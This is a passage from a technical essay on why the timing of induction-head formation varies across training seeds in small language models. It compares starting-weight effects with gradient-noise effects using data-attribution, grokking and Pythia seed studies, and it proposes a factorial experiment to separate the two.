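Neither theory covers attention or the Adam optimizer, and neither establishes how large the noise is relative to the starting weights when a language model forms its induction circuit.

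### Lucky batches

With some seeds, the circuit might form early because the first few thousand batches happen to contain especially useful text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, come closest to testing this idea in language models. They retrained Pythia models from 14 to 160 million parameters with the original seeds and data order, and estimated how much each training sequence contributed to a chosen induction head. The top 10% of sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these sequences were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code.

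Deleting highly influential sequences, up to 10% of the total, delayed the head or weakened its growth. Duplicating influential sequences made the head form earlier. The models eventually reached similar scores either way, so these sequences affected how fast the head formed more than the final result.

However, influential sequences were spread evenly over training and did not cluster just before the head formed. Chen and colleagues swapped influential sequences from earlier or later steps into steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the 14M run, and these also worked better than random ones. The head's score still rose when they ignored a random 95% of the sequences in the window. They conclude that the circuit develops through steady accumulation and does not depend on a few special examples.

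The number of influential sequences varies too little between seeds to explain a 10% spread in timing, which is good evidence against lucky batches. A thousand Pythia steps use 1,024,000 sequences. If a tenth of all sequences are influential and the order is random, the number in those steps varies between seeds by about 0.3%. Long repetitive documents that fill ten sequences in a row would raise this to about 1%.

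The masking experiment is weaker evidence about noise at a saddle. In the 14M model, the head's score had already begun to rise by step 1,000, so the masking probably came after the model had left the saddle.

The random deletions are better evidence about the effect of data order, because in the three larger models they began at the start of training. Chen and colleagues found that deleting random sequences had a negligible effect. But deleting a random tenth of a batch changes its gradient only about a quarter as much as replacing the whole batch. If a new data order typically shifted the timing by 8%, the deletions would shift it by roughly 2%, which would be hard to see on a curve. The result therefore makes a large effect of data order unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

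### Waiting times in two other transitions

Two studies from 2026 measure how much the timing of other sudden changes in small networks varies across seeds. Neither measures when induction heads form, but they show that a similar spread can arise with or without gradient noise.

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained a four-layer transformer on strings that each had K possible answers, with an extra token that selected the right one. The model first learned to spread its predictions evenly over the K answers, then plateaued before suddenly learning to use the selector. Across nine settings with three seeds each, the standard deviation of the waiting time ranged from 22% to 71% of its mean, with a median of 31%.

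The plateau was a saddle with a very shallow escape direction, which had at most 1/500 the curvature of the steepest direction. Successive weight changes were almost unrelated on the plateau but pointed in similar directions once the model began to escape.

More noise made the wait longer. With a batch size of 128, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. In gradient flow, the same change would shorten it almost sevenfold. With the learning rate fixed at 0.001, the model needed 23,200 steps with a batch size of 32 and 1,000 with a batch size of 512.

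Sahasrabudhe attributes most of this 23-fold difference to the number of examples processed, and the remaining 1.8-fold difference to noise. This is a reasonable way to compare how much computation training takes, but it understates how much the result conflicts with gradient flow. Gradient flow uses the average gradient at every step, so a larger batch should not reduce the number of steps at all.

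These comparisons used one seed per setting, so part of the 1.8-fold effect could be chance. The learning-rate effect is larger than the usual spread between seeds, but it did not appear in the three-seed runs on the smallest dataset, where the highest learning rate gave the shortest average wait.

The second study, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026), concerns grokking, where a network memorises its training examples long before it can solve new ones. Kataria trained simple networks without attention on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. Every step used the whole training set, so the runs had no gradient noise from sampling batches. The time to generalise still varied between starting weights, with a median spread of 8% over ten settings with five seeds each.

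Kataria gives 18% as the largest spread, at a setting near the boundary where networks stop generalising within the training budget. But the results table also lists a spread of 68% for a fast setting, where the mean time was 350 steps and one of the five runs never generalised. The median spread is safer to rely on. It shows that starting weights alone can produce about as much spread as the 10% estimated for induction heads in small language models, but not that they cause the spread in those models.

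### Separating weight seeds from data seeds

A direct test would train every combination of several sets of starting weights and several data orders. With starting weights i and data order j, the emergence time t can be split as

$$\ln t_{ij} = \mu + w_i + d_j + c_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where μ is the average, w is the effect of the starting weights, d is the effect of the data order, c is the effect of their particular combination, and e is what still varies when both are fixed. Gradient flow predicts that only w varies. Fixing the data order and changing the weights, then doing the reverse, gives a first estimate. A single fixed choice isn't enough, though, because the combination may matter more than either part.

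The saddle equation shows why. The table gives the calculated, not measured, share of the variance in timing that comes from each source, assuming that a given data order pushes every starting point by the same ξ.

| Noise as a share of the variance in a(0) + ξ | Starting weights | Data order | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One escape direction, 1% | 83% | under 1% | 17% |
| One escape direction, 10% | 51% | under 1% | 49% |
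| One escape direction, 50% | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| Many escape directions, 10% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Many escape directions, 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The same noise from data order can speed up one run and delay another, depending on which side of the saddle each starts. A study that averaged over starting weights could therefore find almost no effect of data order even when noise was important.

Runs with the same starting weights and data order would measure e, including the effects of hardware and rounding. Each run should repeat the full recipe on ordinary hardware, because exact replay, as in OPEN-1B, would remove the variation the test needs to measure.

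The six extra 160M runs in PolyPythias were meant for part of this test. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, the "data-seed" and "weight-seed" runs let researchers study the two effects separately. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the three "weight-seed" runs have the same starting weights and data order as the original Pythia 160M. Even so, by the end of training these runs were as far from the original as the runs with different data.

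The "weight-seed" models therefore can't measure the effect of starting weights. They may give a rough estimate of e, although the runs may differ in Adam optimizer history as well as hardware. Tang and colleagues added two models with the same data order but different starting weights, which partly fills the gap.

The three data-seed runs share their starting weights with the original, so they can already be used to test the main prediction of gradient flow. No one appears to have published the timing of induction heads in any of these runs. The released checkpoints are far apart, but one is at step 512, when the previous-token score is partway through its rise. If the runs' curves have the same shape, a 5% difference in timing would change the score at that step by about 0.03.

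A new experiment could take fairly little compute. Pairing each of six sets of starting weights with each of six data orders would give 36 runs. If each stopped at step 3,000, they would take 108,000 steps in total, compared with 143,000 for one full Pythia run. Repeating six of the combinations would add 18,000 steps. Saving a checkpoint every 50 steps, as Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did for *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, would add an error of about 1.4% to timing estimates near step 1,000, small enough to study a spread of 10%.

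### How the two accounts compare

The case for gradient flow from random starting weights is that it can produce the observed spread in timing on its own. A simple saddle with random starting weights gives a spread of 2 to 15%, depending on the number of escape directions, and the timing in small language models differs by about 10% between seeds. In the parity and image-label tasks, runs with the same starting weights learned at similar times despite different data orders. Pythia's large batches should also keep gradient noise low.

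Noise could matter because practical learning rates are far from the limit in which SGD becomes gradient flow. Tiny early perturbations also make language-model runs diverge, and no one has found anything in the early weights that predicts which head will later form. Starting from a trained model's weights shifts the onset, but those weights already contain a circuit. Noise could therefore still explain why runs from nearly equal random starts differ.

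| Change | Gradient flow | Noise that pushes runs off the saddle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data order, same starting weights | Same timing | Different timing | Little change in two synthetic tasks; untested for induction in language models |
| Larger batch, same learning rate | Same number of steps | Slightly more steps | Far fewer steps |
| More heads or greater width | Less spread | Less spread | Not measured for induction |
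| Many more seeds | Very late runs if parts must grow together | Fewer very late runs | Too few seeds in language models |

Induction heads in language models begin to form after fewer updates when batches are larger. This counts against both simple accounts and fits better with the idea that noise slows the heads' growth.

Adam could produce such a slowdown without adding to the spread between seeds, because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. When noise accounts for most of that size, useful progress per step grows roughly as the square root of the batch size B, so the number of steps before induction heads emerge should fall as B^−0.5. The fitted exponents for induction heads were −0.37 and −0.47. Noise could therefore largely explain when induction heads typically emerge, while starting weights explain most of the variation between seeds.

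A better test of noise is how the spread changes with batch size. If weak gradient noise caused the spread, it should shrink roughly as 1/√B, or nearly sixfold between batches of 16 and 512. The measured spreads were 7% and 8%. This favours starting weights as the cause, but only slightly, because each figure comes from three seeds and much of the spread could come from rounding the timing to checkpoints.

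Width doesn't distinguish between the accounts, since extra heads can average out both random starting weights and independent noise. It may still affect when the circuit typically forms. In the retrained Pythia runs, Chen and colleagues' formation window for the chosen induction head ended near step 2,000 at 14M, 1,200 at 31M, 1,000 at 70M and 800 at 160M. This agrees with the studies that found an earlier rise in larger models, but there was only one seed per size, and the end of the window marks when the score is already high, not when it starts to climb.

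If the circuit's parts must grow together, very late runs could help show whether starting weights or noise sets the timing. With growth da/dt = ca², gradient flow allows some runs to wait many times longer than the median. Noise of constant strength s makes waits much longer than about (cs)^(−2/3) exponentially rare, but noise that vanishes at the saddle does not limit waits this way. The wide scatter in when Pythia models learn string copying could reflect a tail of very late runs, but ten seeds per size are too few to tell. Retraining the slowest runs from the same starting weights with new data orders would be more informative. These runs should be slow again if starting weights caused the delay, while most should finish closer to the usual time if noise caused it.
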